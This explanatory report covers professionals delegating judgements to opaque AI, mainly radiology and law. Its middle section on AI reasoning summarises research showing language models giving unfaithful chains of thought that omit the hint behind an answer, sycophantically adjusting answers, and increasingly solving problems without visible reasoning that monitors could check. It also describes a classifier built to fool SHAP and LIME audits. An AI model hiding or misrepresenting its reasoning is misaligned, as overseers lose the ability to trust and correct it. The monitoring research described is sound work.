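# How professionals delegate high-stakes judgements to opaque AI systems

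## What does it mean to delegate a professional judgement to an opaque AI system?

To delegate a professional judgement to an AI system is to let the system settle all or part of a judgement for which a professional or an institution is accountable. Doctors do this when they act on software that reads scans, and lawyers do it when they base an argument on a chatbot's research. Judges, social workers, bankers and military officers also use systems that score, rank or recommend. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the user cannot follow how the system gets from input to output, and often the developer cannot fully follow it either. Most of the evidence on delegation comes from medicine, and findings about doctors may not hold for judges or loan officers.

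Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, is working through a queue of chest scans that software has already analysed. The software flags one scan for a possible collapsed lung, with a score of 0.87 and no reasons. She has to decide what to report, and the ward will treat the patient based on her report.

### What makes a judgement professional, and what makes it high-stakes

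A professional judgement is a conclusion that a trained person reaches under uncertainty and then answers for. The radiologist faces an ordinary kind of uncertainty, since a thin pale line near the ribs may be the edge of a collapsed lung or only a fold of skin, and no rule settles every case. Her training prepares her for the cases that no rule covers. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, treatment and inference. Inference is the reasoning a practitioner needs when the diagnosis does not make the right treatment obvious. Abbott counts an occupation as a profession only if its members can abstract their knowledge to solve new problems and carry their practice into new areas.

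Regulators insist that professionals who delegate the work of judging to AI remain responsible for the conclusion. The British General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI, while the people who created, tested and updated the technology remain responsible for that work. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* takes the same position. So does the D.C. Bar, the lawyers' association in Washington, which holds the lawyer responsible for verifying the final output however the work was done.

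A judgement is high-stakes when a mistake can lead to someone losing their life, liberty, home, livelihood or children, and is hard or impossible to put right. For example, a large collapsed lung can kill within hours if it is missed.

### Four degrees of delegation

How much the radiologist delegates depends on when the output reaches her and on what happens if she does nothing.

In the lightest form of delegation, the radiologist reads the scan and records her finding before she sees the software's alert. If the two agree she moves on, and if they differ she looks at the image again. The alert can change her mind, but she makes the decision. Experimenters like this design because they can compare a person's judgement before and after seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and found that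 20 used this sequence, while four showed the advice together with the case (some did both). Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, so the results may not apply to specialists. In a hospital, the software's mark may already be on the screen when the radiologist opens the scan, in which case she never forms an independent opinion to compare with it.

A hospital can also let the software sort cases by urgency, so that an alert moves a scan from fortieth place in the queue to first. The radiologist still reads every scan and writes every report, but the software determines who waits. When the software gets the order wrong, the person harmed is likely to be a patient whose scan raised no alert and stayed in the queue before any doctor had formed an opinion that could correct the error. Some British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) use AI to triage patients by clinical need, according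 to a poll by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, reported in the Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*.

In a fuller form of delegation, the software writes a draft that stands unless someone changes it. A radiologist opens a scan, finds a finished paragraph reporting a collapsed lung, and either edits it or signs it. Eleven per cent of British radiology departments use AI to draft reports, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, which drew on a 2025 census of departments. Drafting is much more common in radiotherapy, where 81% of cancer centres use AI to outline tumours and organs on the images that guide treatment. An oncologist then checks the outlines, and three quarters of those centres report a lighter workload. The time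 saved comes from checking an outline instead of drawing one, so the value of the arrangement depends on what the check involves. Writing about AI agents that produce software, Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person who understands nothing about an output can still satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection. He accepts that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it, but he objects to approving an output when nobody could retrieve the grounds for it.

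In the fullest form of delegation, the software decides and no one reviews the individual case. In radiology, the software would report every scan that scores below some cut-off as "normal", and no radiologist would open those scans. Banks have long handled card fraud in a similar way. Software blocks a payment in seconds, and a person looks into it only if the customer objects. People still exercise judgement in such a system when they choose the cut-off, and they may do so again later by auditing a sample of past decisions.

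One product can work at several of these degrees at once, for instance by reordering the queue and drafting the report. A higher degree is not always riskier, since a draft that the radiologist reads carefully may do less harm than a sorting rule she never thinks about.

### What the software is

The software behind the alert is a trained neural network, which is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The scan enters the network as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and passes on the sums that are above zero. The next layer does the same with what it receives, and so on, until the last layer produces a single number, here 0.87.

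The network's weights start out random, so its output is useless at first. Developers then run it on a large collection of scans that radiologists have already labelled and measure how far each output is from its label. An automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the outputs match the labels most of the time, though nobody has written down what a collapsed lung looks like. Someone also chooses the score above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold means fewer missed cases but more false alarms. A score of 0.87 can't be assumed to mean an 87% chance of a collapsed lung unless someone has checked that it does.

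A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network too. It takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model first on large amounts of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. A lawyer who asks for precedents receives text generated this way, so a citation can be correctly formatted but refer to no real case. Many current models also write out their reasoning before the answer, in what is called a chain of thought, but this may not reflect what produced the answer.

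### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. All three can affect the radiologist's alert.

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. The company that sells the software may refuse to disclose which scans it used for training or how the network is built, because competitors would benefit. A regulator or a purchasing hospital could in principle fix this by demanding disclosure. Burrell's next source is technical illiteracy. Most radiologists could not read the code even if they had all of it. Training helps, as does having an engineer on the hospital's staff.

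Neither remedy addresses the remaining source of opacity, which is complexity. An engineer with complete access and every relevant skill would find millions of weights, none of which stands for "collapsed lung" in any obvious way. The engineer could repeat the calculation for this scan and get 0.87 again, but still couldn't explain in terms a doctor could use why the result was not 0.2. Interpretability research, which tries to find meaning in a network's internal workings, has so far recovered parts of such an explanation. Burrell's distinction matters in practice because institutions often respond to complexity with remedies for secrecy, such as publishing documents about the system, which don't help the radiologist understand the result.

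A professional can also know how accurate a tool is without knowing why it gave a particular result. Suppose a hospital tests its software on 1,000 of its own scans, 20 of which show a collapsed lung. The software raises an alert on 18 of those 20 and on 49 of the other 980, a false alarm rate of 5%. So 18 of its 67 alerts are correct, a little over one in four. Of the 933 scans without an alert, only two show a collapsed lung. The hospital has learned that an alert calls for a careful look and that the absence of one is usually reassuring, even though it doesn't know how the software works.

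The radiologist cannot tell from the test whether the alert in front of her is one of the 18 or one of the 49. Knowing the reason for the alert might help. If she learned that a skin fold had raised the score, she could dismiss the alert. Professionals can also understand how a system works without knowing how often it is wrong, as when a developer publishes a simple scoring rule that anyone can follow by hand but nobody has checked against patients. Even test results can go out of date, because a new scanner or a different mix of patients can change the error rates while the software stays the same.

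In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of doctors said that, for them to adopt AI tools, it was important that a trusted body validate the tools' safety and efficacy and continue to monitor them.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. The radiologist trusts the software if she believes it will help her get uncertain cases right. She relies on it when she acts on its output, for example by telephoning the ward because of the alert. Raees and Papangelis point out that each can occur without the other. On a night shift with eighty scans waiting, she may think the software is mediocre and still read the scans in the order it sets, because she has no other order to follow.

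Questionnaires measure attitudes and can miss behaviour. In a survey by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, only 1% of doctors said they would follow an AI system's judgement when they disagreed with it, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. This figure reflects what doctors expect of themselves and does not show what they do at the end of a long shift. It also leaves out cases in which the system's output shaped their opinion before they could disagree with it.

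Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and researchers often call it automation bias. For example, the software mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a lung, the radiologist accepts the alert, and a surgeon puts a drain into a healthy chest. The radiologist can also over-rely on the absence of an alert, if she skims a scan that the software didn't flag and misses a small tumour. In law, the typical case is a lawyer who files a citation that a language model invented. The Bar Standards Board (2026), which regulates barristers in England and Wales, issued guidance on AI in May 2026, partly in response to misuse and to *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a judgment about court papers that cited non-existent cases.

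Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting the system when it is right. For example, after three false alarms in one morning, a radiologist dismisses a fourth alert that is correct, and the patient goes home with a collapsed lung. Her reaction is understandable when most alerts are false, which is partly why under-reliance is hard to correct through training.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when that improves the decision and departing from it when it does not. Frequent agreement with the system does not prove that reliance is appropriate. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without ever distinguishing good advice from bad. Judging whether reliance was appropriate also requires knowing the correct answer (the ground truth), which a radiologist does not have when she makes her decision. A later scan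 may provide it within a day, but a judge who refuses bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

### How many doctors and lawyers use AI

Use has risen fast in both professions, though the figures depend heavily on the question asked. In early 2026, 72% of American physicians told the American Medical Association that they used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. But its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), described all 81% as users.

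European figures are lower. A survey by the Royal College of Physicians of Ireland and the consultancy EY (2026) found that 58% of physicians in Ireland used AI. In the Clinical Services Journal poll, 28% of more than 2,100 British GPs did. The Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians artificial intelligence in healthcare* measured how often doctors used AI in clinical practice in June 2025, and 16% of its 571 respondents used it every day, 15% weekly and 30% never. A doctor who tried a tool twice would count as a user in some of these surveys but as a rare user in the *Snapshot*, so the gap between countries is probably smaller than it looks. AI use is more common in radiology. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 75% of British radiology departments use AI, most often to pick out features of interest on scans.

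The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of Texas lawyers now use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. The American Bar Association also found that 30% of lawyers used it in 2024, according to the ABA Journal. The Legal Services Research Centre's *Generative AI Use in the Legal Profession* (2026) draws on a voluntary census of 1,887 lawyers in the Australian state of Victoria, where 37% of lawyers but only 15% of barristers used AI. Nine in ten of the users said they checked its accuracy, most often by comparing the output with other sources.

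Doctors and lawyers mostly use AI for tasks other than making a diagnosis or a legal decision. American physicians most often use it to summarise medical research and standards of care (39%), and only 17% use it to assist diagnosis. Lawyers in Victoria, Australia, use it mainly to gather information, draft and handle administration. But this help is hard to separate from the judgement itself, because a doctor who prescribes on the basis of a research summary has let the software select which findings she considers.

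## How much of an AI system's reasoning can anyone see, including its developers?

Developers can see every number an AI system calculates, but they can turn only some of the calculation into reasons that a person could weigh. Their customers usually see less. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally" (*Transformer Circuits Thread*). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), discusses such models under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand". How much a professional can learn about a particular output depends on the kind of system and on what its supplier chooses to show.

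### Heat maps and feature scores

The software that gave the radiologist a score of 0.87 might also show a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the scan that most affect the score. One method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Another covers one small patch at a time, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. If covering the top of the left lung lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.30, the software colours that patch red.

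A heat map shows where the network responded, but not why. The patch would be just as red if the network had responded to a fold of skin there instead of the edge of a collapsed lung. Some maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erases its training, and drew the maps again. Maps from some popular methods barely changed, because they mostly traced edges in the picture. Other methods passed the test because their maps did change.

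Heat maps are more useful for catching a network that has learned the wrong thing. Many scans of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, so a network can score well in tests by detecting tubes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) reports that a network of this kind did worse on patients without a drain, who are still waiting for treatment. An engineer who finds the red patch on the tube in most of a hundred heat maps has good reason to suspect this fault.

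Banks, courts and social services often use risk models that take in a table of facts about a person. Software can calculate a feature score for each fact, which is its share of the model's output. Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant a 10% risk of default and gives one applicant 40%, because she has missed payments and has just changed jobs. With the missed payments alone the model would give 25%, and with the new job alone 15%. The missed payments therefore add 15 points if the software counts them first and 25 if it counts them second, an average of 20. The new job adds 5 or 15, an average of 10. The two scores add up to the 30 points that separate her from the average applicant. This average over every possible order is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory. A widely used tool called SHAP estimates it for models with many inputs.

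Feature scores describe the model, so a high score for the new job doesn't establish that changing jobs makes people default. The software calculates the scores by running the model on invented applicants, created by swapping some of the real facts for others. Slack and colleagues exploited this step in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that detected invented cases and classified those by a harmless fact, but classified real people by race. The feature scores often attributed the decisions about real people to the harmless fact. Few banks would deliberately build such a model, but the experiment shows that correctly calculated scores can still give a false account of a real decision.

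### Chains of thought

A language model's chain of thought may give the user something closer to a colleague's reasons, because the model can use what it has written to reach its answer. If a model working out a dose writes that a 60 kg patient at 2 mg per kg needs 120 mg, the figure of 120 becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. Training can strengthen the link between the text and the answer, because developers reward models for correct answers, which favours written steps that help to produce them.

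OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much a reader can learn from a model's chain of thought. In 13 evaluations, a second AI model tried to predict facts about the first model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a particular hint. The second model did far better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), an earlier joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect and warned that it might not remain possible.

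People can follow a model's chain of thought only if it is written in language they understand, and some models have started to drift away from standard English. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently published chain-of-thought passages with "plain-language interpretations" beside them, presumably because readers could not have followed the originals.

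A readable chain of thought may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen, each with its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has processed the question and then write an argument to fit. Researchers test for this by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.
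- The model may need the extra calculation that comes with writing more words, although the words themselves don't describe that calculation. Researchers delete or alter some of the steps and check whether the answer suffers.
- The exact choice or order of words may carry information that no ordinary reader would notice. Researchers reword the text without changing its meaning and check whether accuracy drops.

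No single test catches all three, so a good result on one of them doesn't establish that a chain of thought is faithful.

### What the hint test has found

In the hint test, a researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B. The researcher then asks again with one line added, for example that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the added line very probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the professor.

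Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer left in the question's background data and an answer that came with a note about unauthorised access. They counted only cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches expected by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. For the hints about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

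The researchers showed that a chain of thought can be long, relevant and convincing and still omit the factor that decided the answer. A professional who reads it has no way of noticing the omission, because nothing in the text is visibly wrong. These figures do not mean that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false, since the researchers chose situations in which the answer could be settled by a short cue, which a model can copy without writing out any steps.

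Both models are now old, and results for newer ones are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's recent system cards, which are published with new models, still record unfaithful reasoning, though faithfulness is improving in more powerful models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that its reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations. The two companies test differently, so their results don't show whose model is more faithful, and neither publishes results for a full set of tests. Mayne and colleagues, cited by Davies and Bearman, work outside the companies and evaluated 18 leading models. They reached a more favourable view, that models' explanations of their own behaviour help people predict what the models will do. Both findings can be true, since an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the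 decisive factor in a particular case.

In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI found most of its models' behaviour fairly easy to detect from the chain of thought, but it had very little success on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to adjust an answer to please the user. This matters for anyone who asks a chatbot for advice. Suppose a lawyer writes, "I think this clause is void. Do you agree?" Like the professor's opinion in the experiment, hers may lead the model to agree and then set out a legal argument that never mentions it.

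*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave a particular answer. If a lawyer checks the steps in a model's argument against statutes and cases, they may all be sound, but she still can't tell from the text whether the model would have argued the other way for a client on the other side.

### Problems solved without written reasoning

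A chain of thought is most informative when the model could not have reached the answer without it, and newer models can do much more without one. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

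In one test, AISI had models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. It estimated each problem's difficulty as the time a strong student in mathematics competitions would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested had reached about six minutes at most. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

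AISI's measurements come from competition mathematics, and nobody can convert them to tasks such as a difficult diagnosis. But many of the questions that doctors and lawyers ask a chatbot would take an expert well under 40 minutes. A model may be able to answer some of these without writing out its reasoning. When it can, any steps it does write are weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that the main cause of the loss of visible reasoning in early training is how well a model predicts text, which developers measure as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without a chain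 of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by draganover, presents further evidence of the same correlation. Since better prediction is one of the main ways developers improve their models, the loss of visible reasoning looks like a side effect of ordinary progress, not a fault one company could simply fix.

Some changes in a network's design have the same effect. Press reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra passes its calculation through the same layers several times before it produces each word, which would let it do more work between words. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Wang and colleagues also found that later training, with rewards and with text from other models, can make a model better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when instructed to. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins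 for monitorability. A model that can leave something out of its reasoning may not do so in normal use.

Developers have some ways to slow or reverse the trend. In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's behaviour is also easier to detect from its written reasoning, though it uses more computing power. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict. They tried it on three models whose written reasoning had become less informative after other training, and monitoring improved in all three. An argument written to fit a conclusion would also earn the reward, so developers still need the faithfulness tests.

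### Reading the network's internal activity

Researchers can also bypass the text and examine the numbers that pass between a network's layers. The simplest tool is a probe, which is a formula that detects a given concept, such as deception. A researcher collects the internal numbers from thousands of cases and fits the formula to separate the cases that involve the concept from those that don't. The formula can then score new cases for that concept, but it can't detect other concepts that the researcher didn't think to look for.

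Another tool, the Jacobian lens, was developed by Anthropic's researchers. It estimates how a small change in a middle layer's numbers would alter the words the model goes on to produce, and averages this over many passages. Researchers can use that average to translate a layer's numbers into a list of words. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the list might include "Texas" even though the model writes only "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. The list can show that a concept was active in the network, but researchers need a further experiment, such as suppressing the concept, to find out whether it affected the answer.

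For years the larger aim of interpretability research was to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. Two leading teams have now moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team at Google DeepMind was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had also shifted, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was making better progress in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team changed direction partly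 because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, which makes tools for examining their internal activity more urgent.

Partial understanding is still useful. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists probes of internal activity among the methods developers already use, and finds that existing methods largely work well for today's systems. One reason is that people can interpret some of the internal workings of current networks, though AISI warns that this may not hold for later ones.

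Researchers could know what every part of a network does and still be unable to say why it recommended one drug over another, because the answer depends on how a very large number of parts act together. AISI also concludes that the emerging methods are not mature enough to make up for what overseers could lose elsewhere.

### What suppliers show their customers

Most of these tools require access that a hospital or law firm does not have. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, checked suppliers' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave customers only a summary of the chain of thought. Anthropic also gave summaries, and for some models it left the reasoning out by default. A lawyer who opens the panel labelled as the model's reasoning may therefore be reading a summary of a text that was itself an incomplete account of the calculation. She cannot run the faithfulness tests that alter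 or reword the reasoning, because she does not have the original.

Developers withhold the full text of their models' reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They make exceptions for some outsiders. Several gave full chains of thought, under agreed terms, to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Davies and Bearman want such access to become routine for governments, accredited researchers and specialist auditors. Hospitals and law firms are not on their list, so even if every developer adopted the proposal, professionals would still depend on someone else's account of how faithful the reasoning is.

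An organisation can see more if it uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. It can then save the whole chain of thought and, with the right staff, examine the internal activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have published their lenses and code for anyone to use. Open weights remove the secrecy, but the model is still complex, and a small law firm is unlikely to employ anyone who could interpret the results.

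### What a hospital or law firm could obtain today

Suppose the radiologist accepted the alert, a surgeon put in a drain, and the lung turned out to be healthy. The hospital asks the supplier why the software scored the scan at 0.87. The supplier can provide the software version, the alert threshold and perhaps a heat map, but not a reason such as "the network mistook a skin fold for the edge of the lung", because nothing in the network records one.

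The hospital can test that idea itself if it can still run the same version. A technician digitally removes the fold from a copy of the scan and runs the software again. If the score drops to 0.20, and removing a similar strip elsewhere leaves it near 0.87, the fold probably caused the alert. The hospital can then collect other scans with skin folds and count the false alarms. This would help staff judge when to be careful, although they still wouldn't know how the network processes folds.

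A law firm that received bad advice from a chatbot can recover the lawyer's prompts, any documents she supplied, the answer and possibly a summary of the reasoning. It could also ask the chatbot to explain its advice, but the reply would be newly generated text, not a record of its earlier reasoning. When OpenAI put follow-up questions to its models in 2025, the models' answers revealed less than the chains of thought that preceded them, which customers often can't read.

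The firm would learn more from its own version of the hint test. It could send the original prompt 20 times, then 20 more times without the sentence giving the lawyer's opinion. It needs to repeat each version because the same prompt can produce different answers. If the chatbot calls the clause void 18 times with the sentence and 7 times without it, her opinion very likely swayed the advice. The firm can do this without seeing any of the model's reasoning, provided the supplier still offers the same model and someone kept the exact prompt.

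## What do professionals do when an AI system disagrees with them and gives no reasons?

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI system's score for a scan has a few minutes to decide what to do, although her hospital could spend a week finding out why the system gave that score. She can look at the scan again, ignore the score or accept it. Researchers have observed professionals doing all three at work. Their choice seems to depend more on how much time they have and what other evidence they can examine than on their attitudes to AI. Some organisations require staff to accept the system's output, so staff have to explain to customers decisions that they neither made nor understand.

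### Three departments of one hospital

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, over ten months starting in January 2019. They followed 40 doctors, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and carried out 33 interviews. The doctors often reasoned aloud to teach trainees, so the researchers could hear much of their thinking.

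Three radiology departments used AI tools. Chest radiologists used one to look for lung cancer on CT scans, and breast radiologists used one to look for cancer on mammograms. Pediatric radiologists used one to estimate bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. All three tools used neural networks and had good published results, but none gave reasons. In each department, radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the tool's result.

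In all three departments, the AI tool's result differed from the radiologist's first opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed. The lung and breast tools usually marked places the radiologists had passed over, and sometimes failed to mark places that worried them. Radiologists could have asked a colleague who disagreed what he had seen, but the tools gave them only a number or a mark on an image, which left them less certain than before. One breast radiologist could not work out why the software had marked some flecks of calcium and not others that looked identical.

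### How the lung specialists probed a result

Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses because of the software. Lebovitz and her co-authors call their method "AI interrogation", although what the doctors examined was the scan, at the places the software had marked. The work went roughly like this:

1. The radiologist read the whole scan, first in 5 mm slices and then in 1 mm slices, and decided which spots were nodules, small lumps that may be cancer.
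2. She clicked an icon to show the circles that the software had drawn, and compared them with her own findings.
3. At each unexpected circle she zoomed in and scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule ends abruptly.
4. She changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and opened earlier scans to see whether it had grown.
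5. She accepted the mark, rejected it, or revised her diagnosis in a way that drew on both opinions.

The AI circled three places that one doctor had not flagged. He checked each one, added two to his report and rejected the third. Another doctor found that two unexpected circles lay on bits of bone that stick out into the chest and can look like nodules, so he dismissed both. Doctors who rejected a circle after this kind of check were more confident in their final diagnosis.

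None of these steps shows why the software drew the circle. The radiologist supplies her own reason, such as "that is bone", which she can defend to a colleague. This method depends on the software marking something she can inspect, because an unmarked scan gives her no particular place to look.

Probing took longer, but the chest radiologists thought it was worth the time because the software occasionally found a real nodule they had missed. When the results failed to load one afternoon, a doctor messaged the technician, phoned him and worked on another case while she waited. She wrote the report without the software only after she learned the service was down.

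### Why the other two departments did not probe

A breast radiologist at the same hospital assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Most of the software's marks fell on tissue that she had already judged harmless, so she glanced at them and moved on. Deciding whether an abnormal area was malignant was harder for her than finding it, and a mark without reasons did little to help her decide. The lack of a mark didn't help either, since one doctor said she could not call off a biopsy just because the software had found nothing.

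Ignoring the software may have led one radiologist to call a patient back unnecessarily. The software had not marked the area that prompted the callback, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it benign. But nobody could be sure the software was right without knowing the patient's health years later.

The bone-age specialists had an easier task and had welcomed the software. They compared a single x-ray of a child's hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. The software gave more precise ages than the textbook allows, such as 11 years 8 months, and entered them in the draft report. One doctor placed a boy between 8 and 9, while the software put him close to 10. She compared the x-ray with the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her own estimate. She had no other slices or views to consult, and she could not tell from a single number for the whole hand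 which bone to check. The software's developers could have supplied a heat map, but the hospital had not installed one.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may explain the difference: whether the tool reduced the doctor's uncertainty, how much time she had, and how much her other imaging tools could show her. They offer these as ideas for further research, and three departments are too few to tell which factor mattered most. Attitudes do not explain the difference, because all three departments were keen on new technology. Senior and junior doctors also used the tools in similar ways.

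Another possibility is that the breast software was less useful. The researchers did not measure how accurate any of the tools was on the hospital's own patients, so they could not say which department's patients did best. They argue that a doctor who doesn't probe the software's results is in effect working with an automated system. This is true of a doctor who accepts every result, but the breast radiologists mostly disregarded the results, so in practice they were diagnosing without AI and with an extra step. In all three departments the tools took up time even on simple cases, because the software gave an opinion on every patient, whereas a radiologist normally consults a colleague only when in doubt.

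### Five years of alerts about blood clots

Professionals can change how they respond to unexplained results as they get used to a system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries that can be fatal if missed. An American health system installed the software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the key image and a heat map, so these radiologists had slightly more to go on than those who saw only a circle. The typical radiologist received almost every alert after opening the scan, so it served as a second opinion during the reading.

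The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and its data begin several years before the software arrived. It compares radiologists with the software on the 53,880 scans for which the researchers had the software's result. On average, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans the software flagged and found no clot in 97% of those it did not flag.

Radiologists disagreed with the AI's flags about as often as with its all-clears. In every 1,000 scans, they rejected a flag about 17 times and diagnosed a clot without a flag about 16 times. The paper concludes that radiologists accept an all-clear more readily than a flag, but only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so two doctors working independently would also agree on most of the clear scans.

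Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of its all-clears throughout.

Individual radiologists varied widely around these averages. Even after five years, some rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them. Among the most sceptical (the 95th percentile in each year), the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% and then rose to about 50%. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, while years of experience made no clear difference.

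The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. A typical radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and saw roughly seven flags a year, so she could have checked each one carefully and agreed with all seven. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half the doctors had stopped judging the flags for themselves.

### Learning or growing over-reliance

The fall from 30% to 12% may mean that radiologists saw from later tests that most flags were right and stopped rejecting the good ones, or that they began to check less carefully and let false flags through. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations and add that hospitals may encourage agreement, since a doctor who overrules a correct flag could face a negligence claim. Staff turnover may also have contributed. The average radiologist was active in the data for less than two years,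 so the doctors who accepted more flags later were not all the ones who had rejected them at first.

An invented example shows why the rejection rate can't settle the matter. Suppose the software raises 100 flags a year, of which 88 are real clots and 12 are false alarms. In the first year, radiologists reject 30 flags, 20 of them real and 10 false. Two years later they reject only 12, and there are two ways this could have happened:

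| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | False alarms accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| Later, if they have learned | 1 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Later, if they defer more | 9 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

The rejection rate is 12% in both later cases. The doctors who have learned can tell real clots from false alarms almost perfectly. The doctors who defer more are now putting nine healthy patients on blood thinners instead of two, but they still make fewer mistakes than in the first year because most flags are right. Since total mistakes fall in both groups, a hospital that looked only at that total might miss the difference between them.

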